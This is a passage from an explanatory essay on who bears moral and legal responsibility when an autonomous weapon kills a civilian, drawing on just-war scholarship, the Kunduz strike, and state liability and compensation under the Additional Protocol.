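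Marcus Schulzke replied in 2013 that responsibility can be shared among the people who build, authorise and use a weapon, in proportion to what each could control. Armies already divide responsibility this way up the chain of command. But when it is split among many people, nobody may bear much of it.

Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), compare such weapons to other engineered products. People set a standard for how often a bridge may fail and hold engineers responsible for meeting it. If a bridge that met a fair standard still collapses, the deaths are terrible, but perhaps nobody is to blame. In the depot case, the questions are then who set the standard and whether the people at risk would have accepted it. The girl gained nothing from the turret, so a standard that suited the depot might not be fair to her.

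Gaps in accountability also occur when human soldiers fire by mistake. In October 2015, an American gunship crew fired on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, after mistaking it for a building held by the Taliban, and killed 42 people. The military's investigation found violations of the laws of war, and the military disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges. The general in charge said the attack was not a war crime because it was unintentional. Médecins Sans Frontières called for an independent inquiry.

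Sparrow was writing about future machines that would choose for reasons of their own, which the depot turret does not do. Its errors are frequent and somebody could have counted them, so his argument doesn't excuse the commander who put it there. The argument applies better to the guard. Devitt describes a condition called guidance control, under which people are responsible for an action only if they could reason it through and decide otherwise. A guard who is shown a crop of 21 by 13 pixels and a label barely meets that condition. Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (March 2026) welcomed the Geneva draft's statement that responsibility cannot be transferred to machines. The statement is sound, but it doesn't specify which people remain responsible.

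### What the state owes

A state can be responsible even if no individual is guilty. Under Article 91 of the protocol, a state is responsible for everything its armed forces do, and must pay compensation for violations if the case demands it. The girl's parents would not have to prove what the guard was thinking. The inquiry into the Tornado shot down in 2003 likewise found serious faults in rules and training without accusing the crew of breaking any rule.

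The state still owes nothing unless it broke a rule, and Article 57 requires it to do what is feasible, which is less than a duty never to be wrong. At the depot, a violation would be easy to show because nobody switched on the floodlight. If the army had tested the turret thoroughly, given the guard a good view and used the light, and the girl had still died, the state could argue that it broke no rule and so owed nothing. In *War Torts* (2016), the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed that states should pay for serious harm by autonomous weapons even when nobody acted wilfully. This would give armies a reason to reduce errors that no court would punish. States that use such weapons have a reason to oppose the proposal, since they would have to pay.

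Compensation under Article 91 can be hard for victims to collect because claims usually pass between governments, and courts often refuse to hear individuals who sue a foreign state over its conduct in war. Many payments are voluntary. After Kunduz, the United States gave $6,000 in condolence for each person killed. In 1996, nearly eight years after the Vincennes fired, it agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian passengers, without admitting liability.

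To support any claim, the girl's parents would also need evidence that the army holds: the eight images, the scores, the software version and whatever the guard saw before he pressed the button. Until September 2026, the Geneva draft included a traceability requirement that would have obliged states to keep such records.
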